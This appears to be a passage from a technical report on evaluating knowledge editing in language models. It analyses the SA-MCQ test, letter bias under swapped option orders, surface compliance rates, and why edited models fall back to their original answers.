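Swapping the order of the options does not remove clues in their text. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 8,128, GPT-5.6 chose correctly 51.5% of the time with the question hidden, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a sample of 400, its accuracy stayed around 50% when Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions.

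*BenchMarker* (2026) describes two ways a model might do this. The model can pick the odd one out, or it can infer the likely question from the options. The second is less worrying, because the model then answers something close to the real question.

SA-MCQ could contain clues of its own, since a model wrote the old answers and the new ones come from a dataset. In the asteroid example, "Aubert" is a bare surname and "John Russell Hind" is a full name. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that such clues are more common when a model writes the options. Models trained to answer from the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, a four-option benchmark, so its options do contain clues, though a model without that training may not use them.

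Hiding the question and showing the two options in both orders tests whether the options themselves contain clues. If the text of the options makes no difference, the rates at which the model picks the new answer in the two orders must add up to 100%, even if the model strongly prefers one letter. For example, a model that picks A 80% of the time would choose the new answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. If the rates add up to 130%, their average is 65%, which is 15 points above chance. The test is also useful on the unedited model, because a higher sum after editing means the edit has made the new answers more attractive even when nobody asks about the fact.

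### Requiring the same choice in both orders

The simplest remedy for guessing and letter preference is to ask each question with the answers in both orders and count a choice only if it stays the same. A model that guesses at random chooses the new answer both times with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If it instead picks A with probability $p$, it chooses the new answer both times with probability $p(1-p)$, because it must pick A in one order and B in the other. This probability is never more than one quarter, and it is zero for a model that always picks A.

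| How the model chooses | New answer, old answer first | New answer in both orders | Old answer in both orders | Choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, A and B equally likely | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Guesses, picks A 92% of the time | 8% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 85.3% |
| Always says A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always prefers the new answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The questions in the last column need their own category. If a researcher counts a question as a failed choice whenever the model doesn't pick the new answer in both orders, a model that guesses at random fails 75% of the time, compared with 50% when each question is asked in only one order. This rule would reduce false surface failure but increase false surface compliance. A question should count as surface compliance only if the model chooses the old answer in both orders.

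A model can choose the same answer in both orders by chance. If its answer changes with the order on half the questions, and the rest divide evenly between old and new, the results look like random guessing. With two orders and three wordings, a guesser would have a $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%, chance of choosing the new answer all six times if the guesses were independent. But similar prompts tend to produce similar errors, so adding wordings helps less than this calculation implies.

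The test should use greedy decoding, so that differences in the model's answers between the orders come from the order and not from sampling. Ok and colleagues asked closed models the same questions twice in the same order. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, changed its answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% when they changed the order.

When letter probabilities are available, researchers can also combine the two orders by multiplying each answer's probabilities and choosing the answer with the larger product. Suppose the model assigns Aubert 0.70 and Hind 0.30 when Aubert is A, then Hind 0.80 and Aubert 0.20 when Hind is A. A is more probable both times, but the products are $0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.24$ for Hind and $0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.14$ for Aubert, so the combined choice is Hind. If the model favours A by the same factor in both orders, that factor cancels out when the products are compared.

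However, the product always gives a winner, even when the evidence is weak. On benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that a similar method raised accuracy by 2.8 points but also raised the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points. They found that dividing out each model's average preference for each letter made the changing answers less lopsided but left the flip rate almost the same. For SA-MCQ, it is best to report the product in addition to the four groups.

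### Other remedies

Adding an unrelated name as a third option lowers the chance of a lucky guess to one third in a single order. If the model must pick the new answer in all three orders, with each option appearing under each letter once, the chance is $(1/3)^3$, about 3.7%. How often the model picks the unrelated name also gives a rough estimate of how often it guesses. If it picks that name on 4% of questions and its guesses are spread evenly, about 12% of its answers are guesses, and a third of those are the new answer.

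The estimate depends on which name is used as the unrelated option. A model can rule out "Lisbon" as the discoverer of an asteroid, which brings its chance back to one half. If the name is another astronomer's, the model might believe that person made the discovery. The experiments with "Cerulean" also suggest that some models would choose an unrelated option to express uncertainty. A person's name taken from another question in the dataset is probably the best compromise.

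Letter preference disappears if the researcher compares the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) describes a version in which the model scores each candidate without seeing the others. *GYROval* reports that dropping the letters lowers accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 7.0 points on CSQA, a test of common sense.

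Scoring the answers separately after the bare question has a bigger drawback for edited models, because it just repeats the likelihood margin, including its bias against long answers. Another option is to show both names without letters and ask the model to write one. This keeps the comparison but brings the test closer to free generation, where the edit already works. It is most useful for diagnosis. If the model writes "John Russell Hind" from an unlettered list but picks Aubert's letter in both orders, the letters may be the problem.

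**Asking for an explanation first.** *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions from 15 benchmarks to 27 models. When the models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text performance. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do better than in free text because they used information in the options.

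Neither arrangement suits SA-MCQ very well. If the edited model explains its answer before it sees the options, it will probably write "John Russell Hind" and then look for the matching letter. That tests whether it can use the format, but no longer whether it chooses the old answer when both are available. If it explains after seeing the options, it may infer Hind from facts about astronomers. The explanation can suggest why the model chose as it did, but *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that models' explanations often do not reflect their reasoning.

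**Giving worked examples.** A few solved questions in the prompt can teach a model the format. In *CARTE*, examples reduced the letter bias of the base model Gemma-4-E2B from 38.3 to 11.2 points. Letter bias here is the share of answers that would have to change letter to match the answer key. The examples did not help models that scored near chance. Examples should use A and B equally often and be unrelated to the edited facts.

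Asking the model directly for a letter, with the options in both orders, remains the best main test. The two runs take only about 1.8 minutes at the speed Gu and colleagues report. Adding three orders of the three-option version and two runs with the question hidden would bring the total to seven runs, or about six minutes per model.

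## Counting the disagreements

Surface compliance and surface failure describe individual edits, so counting them requires both test results for each edit. Two editors could have the same overall score on each test and still differ greatly in how often the model's generated answer and multiple-choice answer disagree.

### Cross-tabulating the two tests

The count starts from a file with one row per edit. Each row records the generation and multiple-choice results for both the edited and the unedited model. Sorting the rows by the edited model's two results gives a table with four cells.

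The split in the example below is made up, but its totals match the rates Gu and colleagues published for RLEdit on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, 72.5% for free generation and 41.9% for multiple choice.

| | Chooses the new answer | Does not choose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generates the new answer** | 380 | 345 (surface compliance) | 725 |
| **Does not generate it** | 39 (surface failure) | 236 | 275 |
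| **Total** | 419 | 581 | 1,000 |

The two tests agree on 616 edits and disagree on 384. About nine in ten of the disagreements are surface compliance. A table of real results would split "Does not choose it" into choices of the old answer, choices of "uncertain", unreadable replies, and choices that change with the option order.

### Stating the denominator

The 345 cases of surface compliance are 34.5% of all edits, but 47.6% of the 725 edits where the model generates the new answer. The second percentage is the better guide to how far a good generation score can be trusted, because it measures how often a model that generates the new answer fails to choose it. If a paper reports "surface compliance of 40%" without a denominator, readers can't tell which of the two rates it is.

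The choice of denominator matters most for weak editors. After Jung and colleagues made a long sequence of edits with MEMIT, the model generated the new answer on 1.4% of questions and chose it in multiple choice on 0.0%. If both scores cover the same questions, surface compliance occurred in 1.4% of all edits but in essentially 100% of those where the model generated the new answer. The first figure looks excellent only because MEMIT almost never got the model to generate the new answer.

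Surface failure has the same ambiguity. The 39 cases are 3.9% of all edits and 14.2% of the 275 edits that failed the generation test. If a report gives all four counts, readers can calculate whichever share they need and its sampling error. For the 47.6% share, that error is about 3.6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

### Comparing each edit with the unedited model

The four counts describe the model after editing, but don't show what the edit changed. To continue the example, suppose the unedited model chose the new answer on 337 of the 1,000 questions, in line with the 33.7% that Gu and colleagues report. The made-up split might be:

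| Result after the edit | Edits | Unedited model did not choose the new answer | Unedited model chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated and chosen | 380 | 145 | 235 |
| Generated only | 345 | 297 | 48 |
| Chosen only | 39 | 17 | 22 |
| Neither | 236 | 204 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **663** | **337** |

Of the 380 edits that pass both tests, 235 are for questions where the model already chose the new answer in the multiple-choice test before the edit. For those 235, passing that test is no evidence that the edit changed anything.

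In 297 of the 345 cases of surface compliance, the model didn't choose the new answer before or after the edit, as one would expect if the old association survived. In the other 48, the model chose the new answer before the edit but not after. A surviving old association can't easily explain those cases, because it was also there before the edit. Damage from other edits or a changed letter preference is more likely.

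The overall choice rate rises by only 8.2 points, from 33.7% to 41.9%, even though 242 choices changed, because 162 moved towards the new answer and 80 moved away from it. Gu and colleagues chart such changes and describe the movement towards the new answer as sparse for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but they don't break the changes down by what the model generated.

### What two overall rates can show

Most papers publish only overall rates, but these still put limits on surface compliance. Let $G$ be the share of edits where the model generates the new answer and $C$ the share where it chooses it. Write $b$ for the share that pass both tests, $s$ for surface compliance and $f$ for surface failure, all as shares of all edits. Then

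$$G = b + s \qquad C = b + f \qquad \text{so} \qquad s - f = G - C$$

The two rates therefore fix the difference between surface compliance and surface failure, but not the size of either. Since $f$ can't be negative, $s$ is at least $G - C$. Every case of surface compliance is also an edit where the model generates the new answer and one where it doesn't choose it, so $s$ can't exceed $G$ or $1 - C$:

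$$\max(0,\ G - C) \ \le\ s \ \le\ \min(G,\ 1 - C)$$

For RLEdit, the lower limit is 72.5 − 41.9 = 30.6% and the upper limit is 100 − 41.9 = 58.1%. At the lower limit, 419 of 1,000 edits pass both tests and none are surface failures. At the upper limit, 144 pass both, 275 are surface failures, and none fail both.

The next table applies the limits to Gu and colleagues' rates after one round of 1,000 edits, assuming that both rates cover the same questions. All figures are percentages.

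| Model | Generated ($G$) | Chosen ($C$) | Surface compliance, share of all edits | Surface compliance, share of generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 0–18.1 | 0–100 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 0–20.6 | 0–26.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 30.6–58.1 | 42.2–80.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 21.2–58.5 | 36.2–100 |

On this assumption, RLEdit and UltraEdit must produce a lot of surface compliance, though their ranges overlap too much to say which produces more. AlphaEdit's two rates are almost equal, but the tests could still disagree on many individual edits. For example, 20.6% surface compliance and 22.0% surface failure would produce the same two rates, with the tests disagreeing on 42.6% of edits.

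### Which questions the published rates cover

It is doubtful that the two rates cover the same questions, because Gu and colleagues describe their groups of questions in ways that conflict.

The paper's appendix charts how often each model chooses the new answer within two groups, labelled surface compliance and surface failure. By the paper's definitions, that rate must be 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, so the charted rates shouldn't vary between models. A caption in the main text also conflicts with these definitions. It describes an experiment with added passages as using surface compliance questions, but according to the text, passages supporting the old answer lowered every editor's new-answer rate, which would be impossible if the rate started at 0%. Perhaps the labels refer only to the generation test, so that "surface compliance" covers every question on which the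 model generated the new answer.

The appendix also says that experiments that don't distinguish the two groups used only surface failure questions. The table of choice rates above doesn't mention either group. If the rule applies to it, its rates without added passages should all be 100%.

The text and the table also disagree about RLEdit and UltraEdit. According to the text, their new-answer rates are lower than the unedited model's, but in the table they are 8.2 and 3.6 points higher, respectively. The text refers to a separate chart, so both could be true if the chart and the table cover different questions.

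The unedited model's results raise two more doubts. It generates the new answer 18.1% of the time, although the old and new answers are supposed to differ. Its choice rate of 33.7% is also lower than in the separate check of option order and wording, where its averages ranged from 38.4% to 51.3%. The lowest average came from three wordings with a standard deviation of 3.04 points, so none of them can have scored below about 34.1%. The table must therefore use a different prompt, different questions or a different way of counting. For example, the check might leave out "uncertain" replies while the table includes them. The 51.3% from the three-option version would then become 33.7% if the model had answered "uncertain" to about a third of the questions.

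The table's choice rates don't come from the questions on which the edited model failed to generate the new answer, because no whole number of those questions gives the reported percentages. The free-generation scores imply that the model edited with AlphaEdit generated the new answer on 780 of 1,000 questions and failed on 220. Its choice rate is 79.4%, but 174 out of 220 is 79.1% and 175 is 79.5%. Likewise, no whole number out of RLEdit's 275 failures gives 41.9%.

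They do fit the questions on which it succeeded, since 619 out of 780 is 79.4% and 304 out of 725 is 41.9%. All 15 first-round rates in the table, for three editors with and without added passages, fit the number of new answers that each edited model generated. If the rates came from all 1,000 questions, all 15 would fit by chance only about once in 250 times. The unedited model's rates don't fit the 181 questions on which it generated the new answer, so its row would have to cover a different group of questions.

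If this reading is right, the limits are unnecessary, because each choice rate is already a share of generated answers. Surface compliance would then be 20.6% of generated answers for AlphaEdit, 58.1% for RLEdit and 62.7% for UltraEdit, or 16.1%, 42.1% and 36.7% of all edits. But a pattern found by trying several groupings is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues link to their code, and rerunning it and saving the result for each question would show whether the reading is right.

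### Scores near zero in a four-option test

Jung and colleagues also report both a generation score and a multiple-choice score. They applied edits from MQuAKE one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model after the last one. Each edit gives the model a false answer. For example, one changes the country where jazz was created to Indonesia. The options in its multiple-choice question are Indonesia, "uncertain", the United States of America and an unrelated answer, jazz. The model writes a short reply, which passes if it identifies the option with the new answer.

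They tested existing editors and their own, GLIME, which trains the model on each new fact while replaying some earlier edits and avoiding weight changes that would interfere with them. GLIME also uses preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies to an unrelated request.

The table gives the two scores as percentages, along with three measures of the model's general abilities. Winogrande tests common sense with two-option questions, SQuAD v2 tests reading comprehension, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its reply.

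| Editor | Free generation | Multiple choice | Winogrande | SQuAD v2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 74.8 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 59.6 | 48.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 43.4 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 48.1 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| R-ROME | 7.4 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| FT-L | 3.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | 17.1 |
| GRACE | 3.5 | 1.0 | 74.8 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
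| MEMIT | 1.4 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 18.4 |

If both scores cover the same edits, surface compliance is between 17.0% and 56.6% of all edits for AlphaEdit and between 19.7% and 36.7% for GLIME. So the editor that scores better on both tests could still have more surface compliance, partly because it generates more new answers.

Five editors score 1% or less in multiple choice, although picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. Such a low score needs an explanation other than ignorance of the fact, and the other columns suggest three different ones:

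- R-ROME, FT-L and MEMIT seem to have wrecked the model. It scores almost nothing on reading comprehension, and on Winogrande it does no better than guessing. A model that writes garbled text scores 0% in multiple choice, not 25%.
- WISE left common sense almost intact, but IFEval fell from 53.2% to 20.9%. The model may often fail to name an option in a form that the scoring accepts.
- GRACE caused no measurable damage, as its three scores match the unedited model's exactly. When the lookup of its stored edits misses, the original model answers and probably picks the United States.

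Only GRACE's score is likely to reflect a real preference for the old answer, and even with GRACE most edits fail outright, because the model rarely generates the new answer either. Jung and colleagues report only how often the model identified the new answer. Separate counts for the old answer, the unrelated answer, "uncertain" and unreadable replies would distinguish the three cases.

A variant of GLIME shows that a near-zero choice rate can be misleading. Without preference optimization, the model generated the new answer on 82.6% of questions but chose it on only 1.4%, so at least 81.2% of all edits would count as surface compliance. With preference optimization, generation hardly changed, at 83.0%, but the choice rate rose to 63.3%. The preference data were general chat replies selected independently of the edited facts, so they can't have taught the model those facts. They probably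 preserved its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. They might also have changed how the weights stored the edits, since both kinds of training ran together.

### How often unedited models reject their own answers

Even a perfect edit would not reduce surface compliance to zero, because unedited models sometimes generate one answer and choose another. Researchers call this a lack of generator-validator consistency, where the generator is the model writing an answer and the validator is the same model judging one.

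The closest match to SA-MCQ comes from Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They asked models for one correct and one misleading answer to a trivia question, then offered both answers to the same model in random order. A model asked for Bruce Willis's real first name might write "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one, and it is consistent if it then chooses "Walter".

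| Model | Rejected its own "correct" answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.1% |
| Alpaca-30B | 20.1% |

Some of these rejections may come from letter preference, since each question appeared in only one order. Trivia was also one of the easier tasks. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B 59.9% when averaged over all the tasks, which included arithmetic and conflicting instructions. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs of answers and judgements, without any labelled data, and raised its average to about 94%. Training can therefore make the two kinds of answer agree much more often without giving the model new facts.

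The rejection rate also depends on how the question is asked. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no questions. Gemma-2-2B, a small unedited model, gave "fruit" as its most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", but replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. This is the same pattern as surface compliance. On trivia questions, the model accepted only 63.7% of correct answers, but these were reference answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model rejects its own answers.

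After training on correct answers only, Gemma-2-2B accepted 99.9% of them. But the correlation between its generation and validation scores stayed at about 0.2, so it had mostly learned to say yes. SA-MCQ avoids this bias by making the model choose between two answers, although it has the letter bias instead.

Newer models still show the gap. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, used several models to score fixed sets of candidate replies. On coding tasks, Gemma 4 31B's generation and validation scores had a correlation of only 0.34.

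Part of the gap comes from how common an answer is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, so a good validator accepts both, but a model will usually write the more common one. For an idealised agent that answers according to its beliefs, Rodriguez and colleagues derive

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y)$$

Here $p_V(y)$ is the probability that the agent accepts answer $y$, $p_G(y)$ the probability that it writes $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ the probability that it writes $y$ when asked for an incorrect one. The factor $r(y)$ depends on how the agent picks among answers of each kind, and Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as 1. Dividing by $p_{G'}(y)$ removes the advantage that common answers have. On a task of naming members of a category, this raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9B from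 0.32 to 0.48, so frequency explains only part of the gap.

The formula suggests an extra test for edits that takes little effort. If a model edited to name Hind also writes "John Russell Hind" when asked for a wrong answer about 14 Irene, the edit may have made the name more probable without making the model treat it as correct.

### Subtracting the baseline

If an unedited model rejects 10% of its own answers, an edited model should reject about 10% of the new answers it generates, provided the edit made them as secure as any other fact. Only surface compliance above that level is evidence against the edit. In the constructed example, the excess is 47.6 − 10 = 37.6 percentage points. The subtraction uses the share of generated answers, not the share of all edits, because a model can only reject an answer it has generated.

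Subtraction slightly understates the problem. Let $r_0$ be the baseline, and suppose that a share $u$ of the generated new answers always lose to the old answer, while the model rejects the rest at the ordinary rate. Then

$$\frac{s}{G} = u + (1 - u)\,r_0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{s/G - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

In the example, $u = (0.476 - 0.10)/0.90$, or about 42%.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In Gu and colleagues' data, the unedited model chose the new answer over its recorded old answer 33.7% of the time, which suggests a much higher baseline. With that baseline, the excess in the example shrinks to 13.9 points and $u$ to 21%. If AlphaEdit's two rates cover the same questions, the edited model rejects at most 26.4% of the new answers it generates, so AlphaEdit would have no excess.

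But 33.7% is probably too high a baseline, because many of the old answers are guesses. A model that switches from Aubert to Hind is correcting a mistake, while one that generates Hind and then picks Aubert is replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. A fairer baseline would use questions that the unedited model answers correctly, each paired with a plausible wrong answer, such as the counterfactual answers that come with ZsRE. It should use the same prompts and two option orders as the main test.

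The edited model should also take this control test on unedited facts. Suppose the unedited model rejects 10% of its correct answers and the edited model rejects 30%. Then, of the 47.6%, 10 points match the unedited model's rejection rate, 20 points probably reflect general damage to multiple-choice answering, and only the remaining 17.6 points are specific to the edited facts.

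## Why a model generates the new answer but chooses the old one

Suppose an edited model writes "John Russell Hind" when asked who discovered 14 Irene, but picks Aubert from the list in both option orders. There are three plausible explanations:

- The edit linked the new answer to the wording of the question, or just to the name "14 Irene". The model writes "John" after that name but can't use the fact in another format.
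- The edit outweighed the old association without removing it, and seeing "Aubert" among the options brings it back.
- The edit, or the hundreds of others made to the same model, damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

More than one of these could be true of the same edit, but they predict different results when the test changes:

| Change to the test | New answer linked only to the wording or subject | Old answer revives the old memory | Multiple-choice ability damaged |
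|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question about Hind that doesn't mention Aubert | Often "false" | "True" | "True", unless the damage extends to this format |
| Multiple choice with another wrong name in place of Aubert | Same choices as the unedited model | Hind | Many errors |
| Multiple choice about facts that no edit touched | As good as before | As good as before | Worse than before |

The published evidence comes from different editors, models and datasets, so it can show that a cause is real but not how much of the surface compliance in Gu and colleagues' results that cause explains.

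### Linking the new answer to the subject's name

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editors on four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not write "English". They also edited the model with the statement that her mother language is *not* English and tested it on the ordinary prompt. Separately, they asked the model whether the new fact was true or false.

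The table gives their results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of numbers show how often the model wrote the new answer, in percent, and the last shows how often it accepted the new fact as true.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" | Accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
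| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits rely on shortcuts rather than meaning. The "is not" test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model that still stores French as Darrieux's mother language would be correct to write that her mother language is not English, so the old memory could produce the same result. They also don't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts. They say that all nine editors fail completely on all four datasets, but on Wiki-CounterFact the edited Llama models wrote the new answer after "is not" only 4.2% to 8.2% of the time.

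The reverse test is more convincing. On Multi-CounterFact, the model generated the denied answer 83.0% of the time, even though neither the old fact nor the edit supports that answer (for example, that Darrieux's mother language is English).

This is partly because these editors change what a feed-forward layer outputs at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". A language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at that token can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. An edit therefore adds the same signal in both cases, and the later layers have to account for the "not". In SA-MCQ, the same signal would favour the token "John" when the model has to write A or B.

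Another benchmark shows more directly that the link is to the subject. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built EVOKE, a set of questions to which the new answer is wrong but which share a subject or relation with the edit. (*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it.) In their running example, the edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J gave to the new answer on questions of each kind:

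| Example question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |

With both editors, the new answer intrudes when the question names the same subject, even if the question asks for a date, but hardly ever when the question asks about the same relation for another company. Fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the new answer's probability to 56.46% on the Amazon type of question. So what an edit becomes linked to depends on the editor.

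The edited models had also learned something they could use to answer related questions. On questions like the one about the founder's university, where the correct answer follows from the new fact, ROME raised that answer's probability from 5.20% to 17.96%. An edit that only made the model output "Steve Jobs" in response to "Microsoft" would not have raised it.

### Changing the format without naming the old answer

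The true-or-false test is closer to SA-MCQ, because the model must use the new fact to produce a different word. The test also leaves out the old answer, so a printed old answer can't have caused the AlphaEdit model to reject 29.1% of new facts from ZsRE.

The scoring makes these acceptance rates hard to compare with the generation scores. Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after. Under this rule, an unedited model would score 0%, and a model that answered at random after editing would score at most 50%. AlphaEdit's score for ZsRE is well above that level on Llama, at 70.9%, but below it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 47.3%. On Wiki-CounterFact, the Llama model accepted new facts roughly as often as it wrote them, so changing the format does not always lower the score.

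If the link to the subject caused these failures, an editor that weakens the link should do better on true-or-false questions. Zhang and colleagues designed LTI (Learn the Inference) to weaken it. LTI trains the edited model to process a question much as an unedited model would if the new fact were in its prompt. Adding LTI to MEMIT on GPT-J cut the new answer's probability on questions like "When was Microsoft founded?" from 33.45% to 19.96%. But when Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama, the edited model accepted fewer new facts with LTI than without it on all four datasets, including 60.0% against 64.4% on ZsRE. This counts against a simple connection between the two problems, although LTI may weaken the link less on Llama than on GPT-J.

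*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents HalluEditBench, a benchmark of more than 6,000 factual errors that three models made across 26 topics. The researchers kept only the direct questions that each model got wrong, so every model scores 0% on them before editing. They also asked about the same facts in rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions.

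Most of the seven methods tested improved the average score on these other forms of question only slightly, or made it worse. The exception was stating the new fact in the prompt. GRACE scored highest on the direct questions but fell below the unedited model on every other form. If GRACE had failed to find its stored edits, its score would have matched the unedited model's. More likely, it sometimes found the stored edit and pushed the model towards a name when the question called for "yes" or a letter.

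The unedited models got every direct question wrong but scored above 0% on the other formats. Part of any gap between formats therefore exists before editing, as it did in the study by Gu and colleagues, where the unedited model rejected its own recorded answers.

### Reviving the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether mentioning the old answer can bring it back. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the ordinary prompt but returns to the old one after a prefix that mentions it. Suppose an edit has changed the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Before "The President of the United States is", they put one of three prefixes:

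- a summary of up to three sentences from Wikipedia about Biden
- Biden's name, repeated several times
- the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a prefix, but with the three prefixes the model returned to the old answer in 72.5%, 68.2% and 34.5% of cases. Efficacy here measures only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one, not whether the model would have written it.

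Those rates come from a filtered dataset. Xie and colleagues first kept facts from CounterFact that the unedited model answered correctly. They then edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the prompts that made at least one of these edited models return to the old answer. The 72.5% is therefore AlphaEdit's failure rate on prompts that had already defeated another editor. If the filter kept a share $q$ of the prompts, and AlphaEdit failed on a share $r$ of the discarded ones, its failure rate on all of them would be

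$$0.725\,q + r\,(1 - q)$$

If the filter kept one prompt in ten and AlphaEdit never failed on the rest, the failure rate across all prompts would be about 7%. Xie and colleagues report keeping 1,011 CounterFact prompts but not how many they tried, so the real rate is unknown. The sample is also small. The 72.5% appears to be 66 of 91 prompts, so the sampling error is about nine percentage points either way.

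The filter doesn't fully explain the failures. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, yet with the Wikipedia prefix it failed more often than ROME (55.0%), MEMIT (52.7%) or MEND (35.2%), whose failures defined the dataset. AlphaEdit's failure rates on prompts from ZsRE, the dataset that Gu and colleagues used, were 43.7%, 61.5% and 45.9%. Edited models do fall back to the old answer, but none of these figures measures how often that happens in ordinary use.

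### From the subject token to the attention heads

Xie and colleagues examined where inside the network models edited with ROME and MEMIT return to the old answer. They ran each model twice, once on the ordinary prompt and once with a prefix added. They then copied the internal state at one token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and measured how the answer probabilities changed.

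Two positions mattered at different stages:

1. In the early layers, the important position was the last token of the subject. To see which answer a state favoured, Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts an internal state directly into probabilities for the next word. The prefix made the new answer less probable at this token, but the old answer still ranked below it. So the prefix interfered with recall of the new fact without yet restoring the old one.
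2. In the later layers, the important position was the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Copying the state there could make the old answer more probable than the new one. The feed-forward layers tended to lower the old answer's probability at this position, while some attention layers raised it.

Each attention layer contains many heads that work independently. Xie and colleagues found the heads whose output most strongly favoured the old answer and set that output to zero. After a prefix, the old answer's probability in the Llama model edited with ROME then fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads therefore help cause the fallback, but they are only part of the cause, because the old answer remained more probable.

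They also used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into separate directions, then removed the few that contributed most to the old answer. This had a similar but smaller effect. Removing the top 10% lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% in the ROME-edited Llama model.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. But every prefix contains the old answer, and attention heads can copy a name from the prompt whether or not the model associates it with the subject. A head that copied "Biden" would also favour "Biden" in the logit lens, and switching it off would lower that answer's probability. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated name in the prefix could test this. If the model wrote that name as often as it wrote the old answer, the original knowledge would have little to do with the result.

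The distinction matters for SA-MCQ because its options include both Aubert and Hind. Copying alone would favor neither option, but a surviving memory of Aubert would favor Aubert.

This experiment didn't use SA-MCQ, so applying the mechanism to it is an inference. The early part of the mechanism probably can't operate there. Xie and colleagues put the old answer before the subject, but SA-MCQ lists its options after the question. Because the model reads left to right, "Aubert" in the options can't change the internal state at the earlier words "14 Irene". Only the later attention heads could bring the old answer back, and they would have to influence the choice of a letter instead of a name.

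### Answers that the model gives and then denies

The harder prompt in Li and colleagues' study of self-refutation comes closer to SA-MCQ. It contains a question, the old and new answers as options, and an instruction to describe the subject before choosing. Some versions swap the options or put the choice before the description. In one example, a Qwen model edited to place the origin of cricket in Australia generates a description of the game that has it created there. The model then chooses England as the correct option, with the explanation that cricket was invented in "Australia's neighbor, England".

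Describing the subject gives the old memory more chances to influence the answer. After reading both options, the model writes the subject's name again and then produces related facts, many of which fit the old answer better than the new one.

A judge model counts a reply as self-refutation if the reply asserts the new answer, then explicitly denies it and does not return to it. The table shows the percentage of edits that produced at least one such reply, to either a direct question or the harder prompt. The "false facts" are invented changes, such as the one about cricket. The "real changes" are events such as Humza Yousaf replacing Nicola Sturgeon as head of the Scottish government.

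| Method | Llama, false facts | Qwen, false facts | Llama, real changes | Qwen, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
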